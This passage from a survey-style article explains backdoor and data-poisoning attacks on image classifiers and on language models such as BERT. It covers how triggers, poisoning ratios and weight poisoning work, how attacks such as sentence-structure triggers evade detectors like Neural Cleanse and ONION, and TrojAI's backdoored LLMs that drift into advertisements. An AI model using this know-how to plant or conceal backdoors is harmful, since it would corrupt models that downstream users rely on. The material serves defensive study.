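Attackers could tamper with the pictures in the largest image collections. These collections are too big to pass around easily, and copyright and privacy rules also limit sharing. Their maintainers therefore publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. A picture can change after it is listed but before a user downloads it. Some addresses are also on domains whose registration has lapsed, so anyone can buy those domains and replace the pictures. In 2023, control over 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M or COYO-700M,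 which each list hundreds of millions of pictures, would have cost $60.

The researchers bought a few of the lapsed web addresses and recorded the requests for pictures, but served none, so they poisoned nobody's data. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the collections for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none, since the one suspicious website was only showing advertisements.

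This attacker can change a picture but not its caption, the reverse of the usual problem with labels. A new picture under an old caption is in effect a mislabelled example, and few people will notice it because nobody looks through hundreds of millions of pictures. Shafahi and Turner's efforts to keep labels correct matter mainly for smaller collections that people inspect.

To measure the effect, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. In a second test, a model classified a chosen picture as unsafe for work more than 90% of the time. These tests show that an attacker can poison a model this way, but neither used a trigger, so they don't demonstrate a backdoor at this scale.

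The researchers notified the maintainers of all the affected collections. By a 2024 revision of the paper, six collections, including LAION-400M, were publishing a hash of every image so that users can discard any image that has changed. They also added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool, which made about three quarters of the requests they saw.

The check also rejects harmless pictures that have changed, for instance because a site resized them. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. A strict user would have to discard most of the pictures that remained. That may be why three newer collections, all released after the first version of the paper, came without hashes. The check also can't detect a picture that was already poisoned when the keeper listed it, because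 its hash will still match.

### How little poison is enough

Chen and colleagues' attack used 57 photographs, but a larger training set might have required more. Attacks on language models apparently do not need more poisoned documents as the training set grows, since about 250 were enough at every model size in an experiment described in heise's *Data Poison in LLMs*. Theorists have asked how few poisoned examples can be enough.

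Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues conjectured in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample* that one poisoned example is enough to backdoor any machine-learning model, and in August 2025 they proved this for linear models. Earlier proofs applied only to attackers who either poisoned a large share of the data or knew every training example.

A linear classifier multiplies each input $x$ by a list of weights $f$ and answers according to the sign of $f^\top x$. Suppose that one corner pixel is black, with the value zero, in every ordinary photograph. The weights then split into two parts, $f = f_{\text{clean}} + f_{\text{poison}}$, where $f_{\text{poison}}$ affects only that pixel. For an ordinary photograph $f_{\text{poison}}^\top x = 0$, and so

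$$f^\top x = f_{\text{clean}}^\top x.$$

A single poisoned example in which the pixel is bright determines $f_{\text{poison}}$, and no clean example counteracts its effect. The classifier gives exactly the same answers on ordinary photographs as it would have without the poison. But if the attacker later makes the pixel bright enough, $f_{\text{poison}}$ determines the answer.

Real data may have no such unused pixel. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction chosen at random is almost at right angles to any given picture. Clean examples then interfere only a little, and the attacker can make up for this with a larger poisoned example. The harm to ordinary performance also stays small. Let $r_{\text{clean}}$ be the average gap between the model's answers and the best possible ones on clean data, and $r_{\text{mixed}}$ the same gap on data with one poisoned example in $n$. Then

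$$r_{\text{clean}} \le \frac{1}{1 - 1/n}\, r_{\text{mixed}},$$

and for 50,000 training examples the factor is 1.00002.

In the current version of these proofs, from 2026, the attacker still has to know details including the architecture, the learning algorithm, the number of training examples and a limit on their size. The attacker also chooses the label. This attacker needs to know less than Shafahi and colleagues' attacker, who knew the weights, but more than Chen and colleagues' attacker did.

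The 2026 version also extends the proof to some neural networks, though not to the kind usually used to classify photographs. The proof requires networks without biases, the $b_i$ that each layer normally adds. Doubling the input to such a network doubles its output, so a large enough trigger will always outweigh the rest of the picture. The proof also requires the weights to stay close to their random starting values, which is most plausible for networks with extremely wide layers.

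In experiments, one poisoned example was enough to backdoor networks with three to five hidden layers, and the backdoor worked on every test input containing the trigger. These networks only chose between two classes, such as vehicles and animals. For the vehicles and animals, the trigger was about four times as large as the largest training image, measured by the length of the vector of pixel values. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so a real photograph probably could not contain such a trigger. Peinemann and colleagues leave the question of whether such a backdoor could evade a detector to future work.

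## Neural Cleanse, TrojAI and the detectors built for backdoors in the weights

Suppose the supermarket begins to distrust its scale. It has the finished network and some correctly labelled photographs, but no training data and no idea what the trigger looks like. In 2019, Yao and other researchers at the University of Chicago published Neural Cleanse, a method for this situation.

### How Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger

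For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest single change that makes the network assign that label to every photograph. It then checks whether any label needs an abnormally small change, which could be a sign of a backdoor. For example, if a backdoor makes a fruit classifier label every photograph with a certain 20-pixel sticker "banana", then changing those 20 pixels is enough to get "banana" for any photograph. Getting "lemon" for every photograph takes a much larger change, because "lemon" has no trigger.

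A change consists of a pattern of colours, $\Delta$, and a mask, $m$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The changed photograph is

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta,$$

pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1 the pattern replaces the photograph, and where it is 0 the photograph stays as it was. For each label $t$, the method looks for

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_x \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x'), t) + \lambda\,|m|.$$

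The first term is small when the network gives the changed photographs the label $t$. The second adds up the mask, so it roughly counts the changed pixels. The number $\lambda$ balances the two, and the program adjusts it during the search so that the change works on more than 99% of the photographs. The search uses the same mathematics as training but adjusts the mask and the pattern instead of the weights. It has to read the weights, so Neural Cleanse is a white-box detector.

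Suppose the search gives a size of 20 for "banana", and 92, 95, 97, 99, 100, 101, 103, 105 and 108 for the other nine kinds of fruit. The median of the ten sizes is 99.5. "Banana" is 79.5 away from it and the others are between 0.5 and 8.5 away. The median of these ten distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 4.0. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation (for data that follow a normal curve), and the score for "banana" is

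$$\frac{79.5}{1.4826 \times 4.0} \approx 13.4.$$

Neural Cleanse flags any label that scores above 2 and lies below the median. No other label here gets past 1.5.

The mean and standard deviation would work much less well. "Banana" would lower the mean to 92 and raise the standard deviation to 24.4, so it would score just under the maximum of 3 for one value out of ten. But medians help only while most labels are clean. If five labels needed a change of 20 and the other five needed between 100 and 108, the median would be about 60, the median absolute deviation about 40, and the infected labels would score only 0.67. Yao explicitly assumes that an attacker who wants to stay hidden will infect only a minority of the labels.

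### What it found, and what it missed

The researchers tested Neural Cleanse on six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. They made four with the BadNets method and got the other two from another research group. All six scored above 3, while the clean versions scored below 2.

In a backdoored face network with 1,283 labels, the method flagged the infected label and falsely flagged 23 clean ones. That number is unsurprising, since about 29 clean labels would cross the threshold by chance if the sizes followed a normal curve. Oddly, the method flagged no labels in the clean version of the same network. Yao did not consider the false alarms a serious problem, because the extra labels were easier to reach than the rest and the repair did not harm the network.

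The search also takes time, because it has to run once per label. Searching the 1,283 labels took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that stops early on unpromising labels. Without the shortcut, searching the largest networks could take 17 days.

In the four BadNets networks, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same place as the real one and looked roughly like it. In the other two, it appeared somewhere else and was about 6 and 11 times smaller. So Neural Cleanse finds a trigger that works, but not necessarily the attacker's. The user can still repair the network with it, either by putting it on correctly labelled photographs and fine-tuning until the network ignores it, or by removing the neurons that respond to it.

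Later attacks broke Neural Cleanse's assumptions one by one. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) found that Neural Cleanse could still detect its faint triggers when they worked on images from every class. When the backdoor affected images from only one class, the method pointed to labels 0, 1 and 2, although the real target was 7. This makes sense because a shortcut from one class to the target does not help the search move images from other classes. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) used several target labels at once, and its CIFAR-10 networks scored at most 1.65, too low for Neural Cleanse to flag them. On a harder image dataset, Neural Cleanse did flag the networks but failed to reconstruct the true triggers.

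Neural Cleanse also failed on backdoors in the architecture, flagging no label in any of the backdoored models tested in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024). But the triggers were also invisible, and Neural Cleanse looks for a compact patch, so the experiment doesn't show whether the architecture or the invisible triggers caused the failure.

The search runs the whole model, so in principle it might find a small sticker that activates an architectural backdoor, as long as the sticker leads to one particular label and the search can reach it by gradual improvements. The repair, however, depends on the backdoor being in the weights, because fine-tuning and removing neurons change only what the network has learned.

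### Spectral signatures

A user who has the training data can search it for the poisoned examples. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) found that these examples leave a trace in the network's features, the numbers that a late layer computes for each input.

The inspector trains a network on the suspect data and collects the features of every example labelled "banana". The inspector then subtracts their average and uses singular value decomposition to find the direction along which they vary most. Each example's score is the square of its distance from the average along that direction. The inspector does this for every label, throws out the examples with the highest scores and retrains from scratch on the rest.

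Why should the poisoned examples lie along the direction of greatest variation? Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs labelled "banana" are really stickered mangoes. The features of ordinary photographs have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the sticker shifts the mangoes by 10 in one direction. The variance in that direction is then

$$1 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 10^2 = 5.75,$$

so it clearly stands out. A typical banana scores about 1 on it and a typical mango about 90. If the sticker shifted the mangoes by only 1, the variance would be 1.05, and the inspector would probably pick some other direction and throw out innocent bananas.

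In the 2018 experiments, the shift was large. The method removed many, and often all, of the poisoned examples. After retraining, the error rate on triggered images was within 1% of a clean network's. Tran and colleagues thought these traces would hinder anyone designing a new attack.

A year later, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) got around the obstacle with poisoned pictures that had correct labels and features close to those of the target class. The test favoured the defence, which was told which class contained the 100 poisoned pictures and could flag 135 pictures there. For most of the pairs of classes tested, the defence found none of the poisoned pictures, and in its best case it found about half. Picking 135 pictures at random would have caught about 15, so in most cases the defence did worse than chance, presumably because the poisoned pictures were closer to the average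 than many clean ones.

Researchers still use the method, on program code as well as images. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) examines it for models that process code, where poisoning 1% of the training data was enough for a 100% attack success rate.

Spectral signatures can reveal a backdoor only if it entered through the training data and the inspector has that data. If somebody edited the weights or the architecture instead, the training data contain nothing to find. Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't use the method because they don't have the training data.

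### Fine-pruning

Gu and colleagues had suggested looking for backdoors in the parts of a network that stay inactive on the user's test images. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) developed this into a defence meant to remove a backdoor without first checking for one.

The user runs clean photographs through the network, deletes the least active neurons in one of its later layers, and fine-tunes what remains on clean photographs. Fine-tuning alone may not be enough, because clean photographs barely activate the neurons that respond only to the trigger, so training hardly changes them. Deletion alone fails against an attacker who expects it and puts the backdoor into neurons that clean photographs also activate, but fine-tuning does change those neurons.

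The combination reduced the success rate of targeted attacks to zero in most of the original experiments. An untargeted attack on traffic signs was harder to remove. Its success rate fell from 99% to 29%, or from 90% to 37% when the attacker had prepared for pruning.

Yao objected that the fine-pruning paper gave no good reason why triggers and ordinary inputs should activate different neurons. It is also hard to know how many neurons to delete, since deleting too few leaves the backdoor working and deleting too many damages the network. When fine-pruning did work against Yao's own face recognition backdoor, it also reduced the network's accuracy by 11%.

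*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tested fine-pruning on backdoors that the researchers had written into the weights by hand, avoiding the idle neurons. After pruning that lowered clean accuracy by 5%, these backdoors still worked at least 81% of the time. But on CIFAR-10, backdoors from ordinary poisoning still worked 93% to 98% of the time. Hand-editing therefore can't fully explain why the backdoors survived, and fine-pruning's good results in 2018 evidently depended on the networks and settings used.

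Fine-pruning relies on the narrowest assumption of the three methods. The backdoor must be in the weights, and either in neurons that clean inputs leave idle or in weights that fine-tuning will change. This assumption fails if the backdoor is a fixed operation in the architecture with no learned weights.

### The TrojAI competition

Most of these tests shared a weakness: the researchers knew which networks had backdoors. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, set up a blind test through its TrojAI programme, which it announced in 2019 and started in 2020. NIST and its partners trained thousands of networks, planted backdoors in about half of them, and released some of the networks for practice. Teams then submitted detection programs, and NIST ran them on networks the teams had never seen, using machines cut off from the internet.

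Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, list 27 sets of networks, with 19,264 networks in all.

| Type of network | Rounds | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Text analysis, such as sentiment and question answering | 6 | 6,882 |
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 |
| Cybersecurity, such as malware detection | 6 | 2,568 |
| Agents trained by trial and error | 4 | 1,912 |
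| Object detection | 2 | 918 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 |

The first TrojAI rounds used traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, with a coloured polygon as the trigger. Later triggers worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour. Some tinted the entire picture, which caused trouble for methods that look for a small patch, such as Neural Cleanse. Some agents had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and walked into lava when the trigger appeared. The organisers also cut the number of practice networks, from 1,000 in the first round to two in one of the last.

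The organisers had to learn how to plant good backdoors in language models. In an early round, a model given the first word of its trigger phrase would often complete the phrase, which made detection very easy. The organisers later trained models to answer the user's question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for an invented product. These models wrote new advertisements to suit the question.

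### How the detectors scored

At first NIST scored detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives a clean network a probability $p$ of having a backdoor, the penalty is $-\ln(1-p)$, which is 2.3 at 90% and infinite at 100%. A detector that always outputs 50% gets 0.69. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities, and they spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities instead of improving their detectors.

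NIST therefore switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. One team, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, reported about 0.90 in two image rounds around the end of 2020. Scores could vary a lot between attacks within a round. When the organisers tried existing detectors on their Android malware classifiers, the best scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one of the poisoning methods.

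The teams mainly either analysed the weights without running the network or reconstructed the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. To analyse the weights, a program computes summary numbers for each layer, such as the largest and average weight, and an ordinary classifier trained on the practice networks uses them to predict whether a network has a backdoor. This is fast, and it works best on small networks and on those fine-tuned from a known original, because the inspector can subtract the original weights. In large networks, normal variation in the weights hides the traces of a backdoor. Reconstructing the trigger takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful approach, especially as the networks grew.

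False alarms were a problem throughout. A badly trained network that keeps confusing two signs can look as if it has a backdoor. Even accurate networks learn shortcuts by themselves, such as that a grassy background means a cow, and an attacker can exploit some of these "natural trojans" just like planted ones. A detector that flags such a shortcut has found a real weakness, but this doesn't show that somebody tampered with the network.

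In its last year the programme also tested ways of removing backdoors, partly because evidence suggested that removal might be practical even where detection is infeasible. It scored repairs on fidelity, which is the share of the attack success rate that the repair eliminates multiplied by the share of ordinary performance that it preserves. A repair that cuts the success rate from 100% to 40% and keeps 95% of the accuracy scores $0.6 \times 0.95 = 0.57$. On language models, the best entry shown in the final report scored 0.52, and an entry under the name of NIST's example program scored 0.45.

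Reese and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that completely removing backdoors remains an unsolved problem, and that methods developed for one kind of network often fail on another. They are most pessimistic about large language models, where they say the number of possible text inputs has made traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible. Their argument about the size of the search doesn't depend on the 194 language models, which are a small basis for so broad a conclusion. Neural Cleanse has to try ten labels on the fruit scale, but a language model has no short list of answers to try. Reese and colleagues recommend combining several safeguards, including checking where data and models come from and monitoring models in use.

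### Whether TrojAI tested architectural backdoors

Reese told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that much of TrojAI's data seemed to have become a standard for research on poisoning attacks. The choice of backdoors in that data therefore matters outside the programme too.

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, reports that TrojAI's "Round 15, 2024" moved for the first time from triggers in the input to Trojans in the computational graph, and that it distributed model files with hidden branches.

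NIST's documents contradict this. NIST usually names rounds by task and date, but its data catalogue, the *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, also calls the January 2022 round "Round 9". If we count forward from that round in NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation*, the fifteenth is a question-answering round from 2023. Majurski (2023) announced it on 23 August that year in *nlp-question-answering-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard*, and NIST describes its contents as text models, some poisoned with a known trigger.

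The ten rounds that date from 2024 don't fit the description either. NIST says that the triggers in the April 2024 language models are in the weights. In the December round, described in NIST's *cyber-git-dec2024*, the organisers trained only the weights of a small network on top of a fixed language model. Childress and colleagues themselves rate TrojAI's coverage of structural backdoors as "minimal" in a table later in the survey.

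All of TrojAI's backdoors were in the weights. Reese and colleagues explain in the final report that they deliberately left out backdoors in the architecture. In their scenario, a buyer receives a finished model and can compare its structure with well-known published designs, and any deviation would need a justification. They considered this comparison relatively straightforward and wanted to concentrate on backdoors that are harder to find. Gu and colleagues had made a similar assumption in 2017. The comparison works for a standard design, but a buyer of a new or heavily customised architecture has nothing to compare it with.

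### BackdoorBench

TrojAI compared detectors on finished models. *BackdoorBench* (2024) compares published attacks and defences. It was built because researchers had tested them under such different conditions that some comparisons were unfair or even wrong. This version includes 20 attacks and 32 defences, with five poisoning ratios, four models and four datasets. Its 11,492 evaluations are a little over a fifth of the 51,200 possible combinations.

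The poisoning ratio is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered, so this part of the benchmark covers weight backdoors that come from poisoned training. According to Childress and colleagues, BackdoorBench includes a few tests of operations that switch part of a network on or off, but no tests of backdoors that have several branches or that a compiler inserts when it converts a model to run on particular hardware.

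## Backdoors in text classifiers and in pretrained models such as BERT

Researchers designed most of these attacks and detectors for images. Text is harder to tamper with unnoticed because words are discrete. An attacker can make a pair of glasses in a photograph gradually fainter, as Chen and colleagues did, but there is no word halfway between "mango" and "pear", and a reader will probably notice a word that doesn't belong. This also limits defenders, who can't apply Neural Cleanse to words without changing the method, because it gradually fades a pattern in and out of a photograph.

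Text models also reach their users differently. If the supermarket wanted to sort customers' comments into praise and complaints, it would probably download a language model that someone else had pretrained on a huge amount of unlabelled text, and fine-tune it on a few thousand labelled comments. Around 2020 that model was often BERT, which Google had released in 2018. An attacker could poison the comments or tamper with the pretrained weights. The supermarket could read the comments to look for signs of poisoning, but it couldn't check the weights by reading them.

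### The first attacks on text classifiers

Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, planted a backdoor in an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative. An LSTM is a network that processes a text one word at a time and carries forward information from earlier words. The trigger was a harmless-looking sentence that made the classifier label a negative review as positive. This was black-box poisoning, because the attacker could alter a small part of the training data but knew nothing about the model or how the victim would train it.

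| Poisoned reviews, for 10,000 training reviews | Success with a 5-word trigger | 10 words | 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57.5% | 72.6% | 78.4% |
| 100 | 82.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% |
| 200 | 96.8% | 98.2% | 98.3% |

With 1% of the data poisoned, only the longest trigger reached the success rate of about 95% given in the paper's abstract. With 2% poisoned, trigger length made little difference to the success rate. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed within about a percentage point of the 84.5% achieved by the classifier trained on unpoisoned data.

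Dai and Chen don't report how many negative reviews the clean classifier classified as positive, so the lowest figures in the table are hard to interpret.

This was the first study devoted to backdoor attacks on text, and later researchers usually treat it as the first such attack. But Li and colleagues point out that an earlier paper, mainly about other kinds of network, had already described an attack on a classifier that judged the attitude of sentences.

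### A poisoned BERT

In Dai and Chen's attack, the victim trained the classifier on poisoned data. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) studied a victim whose own data are clean. The attacker puts a backdoor into the weights of a pretrained model such as BERT and publishes the model, perhaps as a copy of the standard version or as a version for a specialized field. The victim then downloads and fine-tunes it. The attacker has white-box access to the weights but does not change the architecture.

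In Kurita and colleagues' attack, the victim fine-tuned all of BERT's weights. Evidence from image classifiers suggested that a backdoor would not survive this, because the backdoors of Gu and colleagues and of Yao had survived only in layers that the user left unchanged.

The backdoor mostly survived anyway, because its triggers were rare words. Fine-tuning changes a model in response to its errors on the victim's texts. A word that rarely appears in those texts causes few errors, so the model's reaction to it stays much as the attacker left it. Kurita and colleagues expected a common word to make a poor trigger, because fine-tuning would overwrite the backdoor and ordinary texts would keep setting it off.

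They assumed that the attacker did not know the victim's fine-tuning settings. In some tests the attacker had the victim's dataset, which is realistic if that dataset is public, and in others only a different dataset for a similar task. The table gives the attack success rate after the victim's fine-tuning, for simple training on poisoned text and for the paper's strongest attack.

| Task | Data the attacker had | Honest model | Simple poisoned training | Strongest attack |
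|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | the victim's | 4.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews | similar (three datasets) | 4.2% | 14.5% to 100% | 100% |
| Offensive tweets | the victim's | 7.3% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Offensive tweets | similar (two datasets) | 7.3% | 74.2% to 79.5% | 96.7% to 100% |
| Spam | the victim's | 0.4% | 97.1% | 57.8% |
| Spam | similar (one dataset) | 0.4% | 97.3% | 60.5% |

On film reviews, the strongest attack cost less than one point of clean accuracy, which was 92.9% for the honest model.

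The filters' performance on ordinary email explains the odd spam results. Kurita and colleagues measured it with a score that penalises both missed spam and false alarms. The filter without a backdoor scored 99.0. After the simple attack the score was 41.0, so the filter was probably passing almost everything, and the attack's 97% success rate means very little. The strongest attack kept the score at 98.8 when the attacker had the victim's data, but with different data the score fell to 68.8, a drop any user would notice. A usable backdoor in the spam filter therefore required the victim's own dataset, and even then it failed on four emails in ten. The researchers suspect that spam is hard to disguise because it contains so many obvious signs.

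The backdoor's success also depended on how the victim fine-tuned the model. When the victim used a higher learning rate, which changes the weights more at each step, and smaller batches of text, the strongest attack's success fell from 100% to between 50% and 63% on film reviews, but was still between 82% and 100% on offensive tweets. Kurita and colleagues suggest fine-tuning at close to the highest learning rate the model can tolerate as a countermeasure. This is a weak defence, because it lowered the accuracy of a model without a backdoor by two points on film reviews, and the backdoor still worked at least half the time.

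Unlike a rare word, a trigger can be a word that looks normal in a review. In one test, the triggers were the names of five technology companies, and the fine-tuned model classified every negative review that mentioned one of them as positive. Its accuracy on reviews without a trigger was 92%. A company could use such a backdoor to improve its own ratings, although the attacker in this test had the victim's dataset.

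### Looking for the trigger word

Kurita and colleagues also proposed a way to find these backdoors. A defender adds each word in the vocabulary to sample texts and records how often it changes the model's prediction to a particular label. A rare word that nearly always does this is suspicious. The trigger words stood out clearly in the review and tweet classifiers, but less clearly in the spam filter, where the backdoor was weaker.

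This check needs only the model's outputs, so a black-box detector can do it. Words are discrete, so the defender has a finite list of candidates to test. But the list quickly becomes too long if the trigger is a combination of words. BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 entries gives about 450 million pairs.

Kurita and colleagues also recommended checking the hash of a downloaded model, though this is no protection against a dishonest publisher.

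When the training data are available, a defender can look for the trigger there instead. Dai and Chen tried this in *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020). Their method uses changes inside the network to find suspicious keywords, then removes the training examples that contain them. Like spectral signatures, it needs the training data, so it can't help someone who only downloads a poisoned BERT.

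### ONION

*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) cleans a suspect classifier's inputs without changing the model. It uses a language model to identify improbable words and removes them before the text reaches the classifier.

It relies on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is. If a language model gives a text of $m$ words the probability $P$, the perplexity is

$$P^{-1/m}.$$

If the words in a four-word comment have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1, their product is 0.0001 and the comment's perplexity is 10. If someone inserts a nonsense word with a probability of one in a million and the other probabilities stay the same, the product falls to $10^{-10}$ and the perplexity of the five words rises to 100.

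ONION deletes each word in turn and measures how far the perplexity falls:

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i,$$

where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole text and $p_i$ is the perplexity without word $i$. The nonsense word scores $100 - 10 = 90$. Deleting an ordinary word with a probability of 0.1 raises the perplexity to about 178, so that word scores $-78$. ONION removes every word that scores above a threshold, which the user can set with the help of some clean texts.

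Qi and colleagues tested ONION against five attacks that insert words or sentences, including those of Dai and Chen and of Kurita and colleagues. The attack success rate fell by 56 percentage points on average, while clean accuracy fell by about one point. Where Dai and Chen's defence could also be used, it reduced the success rate by 16 points, while ONION reduced it by 44.

Many attacks still succeed after a fall of 56 points. In one test, ONION removed the trigger from 690 of 912 film reviews, and the attack still succeeded on 18% of these. ONION missed the trigger in the other 222, and the attack succeeded on all of them. Overall, 38% of the attacks succeeded.

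ONION uses neither the training data nor the internals of the suspect model, so in principle it would work as well against an architectural backdoor as against a weight backdoor, provided the trigger is a word that is out of place.

### Triggers in sentence structure

Attackers could avoid ONION by not inserting anything, as some of the same researchers at Tsinghua University showed half a year later. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) used the grammatical structure of a sentence as the trigger, so a review phrased in a certain way activated the backdoor.

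The attacks targeted LSTM and BERT classifiers of film reviews, offensive language and news topics. Without a defence, their success rate was between 91.5% and 99.9%, even when the victim fine-tuned the backdoored BERT on clean data. The averages below cover the same tests and come from the paper's results with the ONION defence in place.

| Trigger | Average fall in attack success with ONION |
|---|---|
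| Rare words | 49 points |
| Rare words, Kurita and colleagues' strongest attack | 41 points |
| Inserted sentence | 34 points |
| Sentence structure | 1.2 points |

(According to the paper's text, ONION reduced each of the older attacks by more than 40 points on average, but the figures for inserted sentences don't support this.)

ONION failed because the rephrased reviews contained no odd word to remove. Their average perplexity was 187, compared with 224 for ordinary reviews and 302 for reviews with an inserted rare word.

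People also had trouble detecting triggers based on sentence structure. Qi and colleagues mixed 40 triggered sentences with 160 ordinary ones and asked annotators to pick out the ones a machine had altered. On a scale where 100 means finding all the altered sentences with no false alarms, the annotators scored 87 when the trigger was an inserted sentence, 73 when it was inserted words, and 10 when it was a sentence structure.

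Since ONION works on single words, the researchers also tried two defences that rewrite the whole text. Translating reviews into Chinese and back reduced the success rate of the older attacks on BERT to around 50%, but that of the structure attack only fell from 98% to 92%. Rewriting every review with a common sentence structure reduced the structure attack's success rate to 62%. But the two defences lowered the accuracy of a BERT model without a backdoor from 92% to 85% and 82% respectively, and the researchers considered neither practical.

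To conceal the backdoor, the attacker poisoned 20% to 30% of the training data, whereas Dai and Chen's attacker needed 1% or 2%. An outsider would struggle to supply that much, so the attack suits someone who trains the model and passes it on. The attack may work with less poisoned data, since *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* reports 91.5% success on BERT with 10%.

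The rephrasing may not fully preserve meaning. In the same survey, structure-triggered reviews scored 66 for similarity to the original text, while Kurita and colleagues' scored 93. If the rephrasing changes what a complaint means, the success rate overstates the effect of the backdoor.

### Triggers in look-alike characters

Li and colleagues hid their trigger from human readers by using characters from other alphabets that look almost the same as ordinary letters. A computer stores these characters as different symbols, so the model receives something it doesn't recognise.

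The attack needed few poisoned examples. In a filter for abusive comments, 87 poisoned comments, or 0.3% of the training data, gave a success rate of 98% with no loss of ordinary performance. In a system that finds the answer to a question in a passage, 27 poisoned examples among about 92,000 gave a success rate of more than 90%. The attack also worked on machine translation models, which generate text.

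Li and colleagues concede that a simple spelling checker can filter out the altered words that deceive a reader, though it may also delete symbols that belong in the text, for example in a formula. They therefore tried a second kind of trigger, fluent sentences written by a language model, which a spelling checker would not catch. With 3% of the comments poisoned, one version of this trigger had a success rate of 97%.

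### What the attackers controlled

These attackers had very different powers, and none of them changed the architecture.

| Work | What the attacker controls | What the victim does |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and Chen | a small share of the training data | trains the classifier |
| Kurita and colleagues | the weights of a pretrained model | fine-tunes it on clean data |
| Qi and colleagues (*Hidden Killer*) | 20% to 30% of the training data, and in some tests also the weights | trains a classifier, or uses or fine-tunes the attacker's |
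| Li and colleagues | at most 3% of the training data | fine-tunes an existing model on the poisoned data |

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* tabulates 28 representative attacks and labels 17 of them white-box, six grey-box and five black-box. These labels don't reliably show whether the attacker had the model's weights. The 17 white-box attacks include Dai and Chen's, which they call black-box, and Li and colleagues', which they call grey-box. All five "black-box" attacks target pretrained models, and the attacker prepares the weights that the victim downloads. The label apparently means that the attacker doesn't know what the victim will do with the model.

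Direct access to the weights was therefore common in research on text, even where the label suggests otherwise. The survey marks only four of the 28 attacks as manipulating the model by means other than poisoned data. Three of these change weights, in one case by editing the model's stored knowledge. The fourth changes the tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces before the network receives it. It comes closest to a backdoor outside the weights, but it leaves the network's layers and connections unchanged. The survey describes none of the 28 as an attack on the architecture.

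### Which defences researchers still use

BERT is tiny by the standards of 2026, and its scores are weak evidence about current models. But the same triggers are still in use. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), a defence paper from November, tests its method on rare words, an inserted phrase and the sentence structures used by Qi and colleagues.

ONION is also still used, mostly as a baseline defence that new work has to beat. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) describes it as a way to find triggers in program code by using the language model to detect improbable pieces of code instead of improbable words.

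ONION's main practical weakness is that it is slow on long texts, because it reruns a language model for every word it deletes. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) looks for the words that contribute most to the classifier's output. This method was about three times as fast and reduced the attack success rate by 48 percentage points on average, four more than ONION. It also helped on long film reviews, where ONION did not work at all.

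*RAP* (2021) detects inputs that contain a trigger by measuring how much a small, carefully chosen change to the text lowers the classifier's confidence. In a backdoored classifier, confidence drops sharply for an ordinary input but hardly changes for one with the trigger, because the trigger outweighs the rest of the text. This method doesn't depend on the trigger being an odd word, but it requires access to the classifier's confidence.

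Triggers in sentence structure remain harder to stop. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, filters that look for inserted words are effective against single words but weak against whole sentences. Methods that reconstruct the text can deal with subtler triggers, but need extra fine-tuning to keep the model accurate. Qi and colleagues' own rewriting defence had some effect on structure triggers, though it was impractical, so *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) slightly overstates the case when it claims that no earlier defence could deal with them.

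Some recent work repairs the model instead of filtering its inputs. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) removes parts of the model, as fine-pruning did for image classifiers, and tests this against triggers that consist of a sentence structure or a writing style, such as that of the Bible. Like the 2026 paper on unlearning, it looks for the backdoor in what the model has learned.

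Most of these defences are for classifiers. The survey finds that defenders have paid little attention to models that write text, and that defences for large language models lag well behind the attacks.

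## Poisoned training data in large language models

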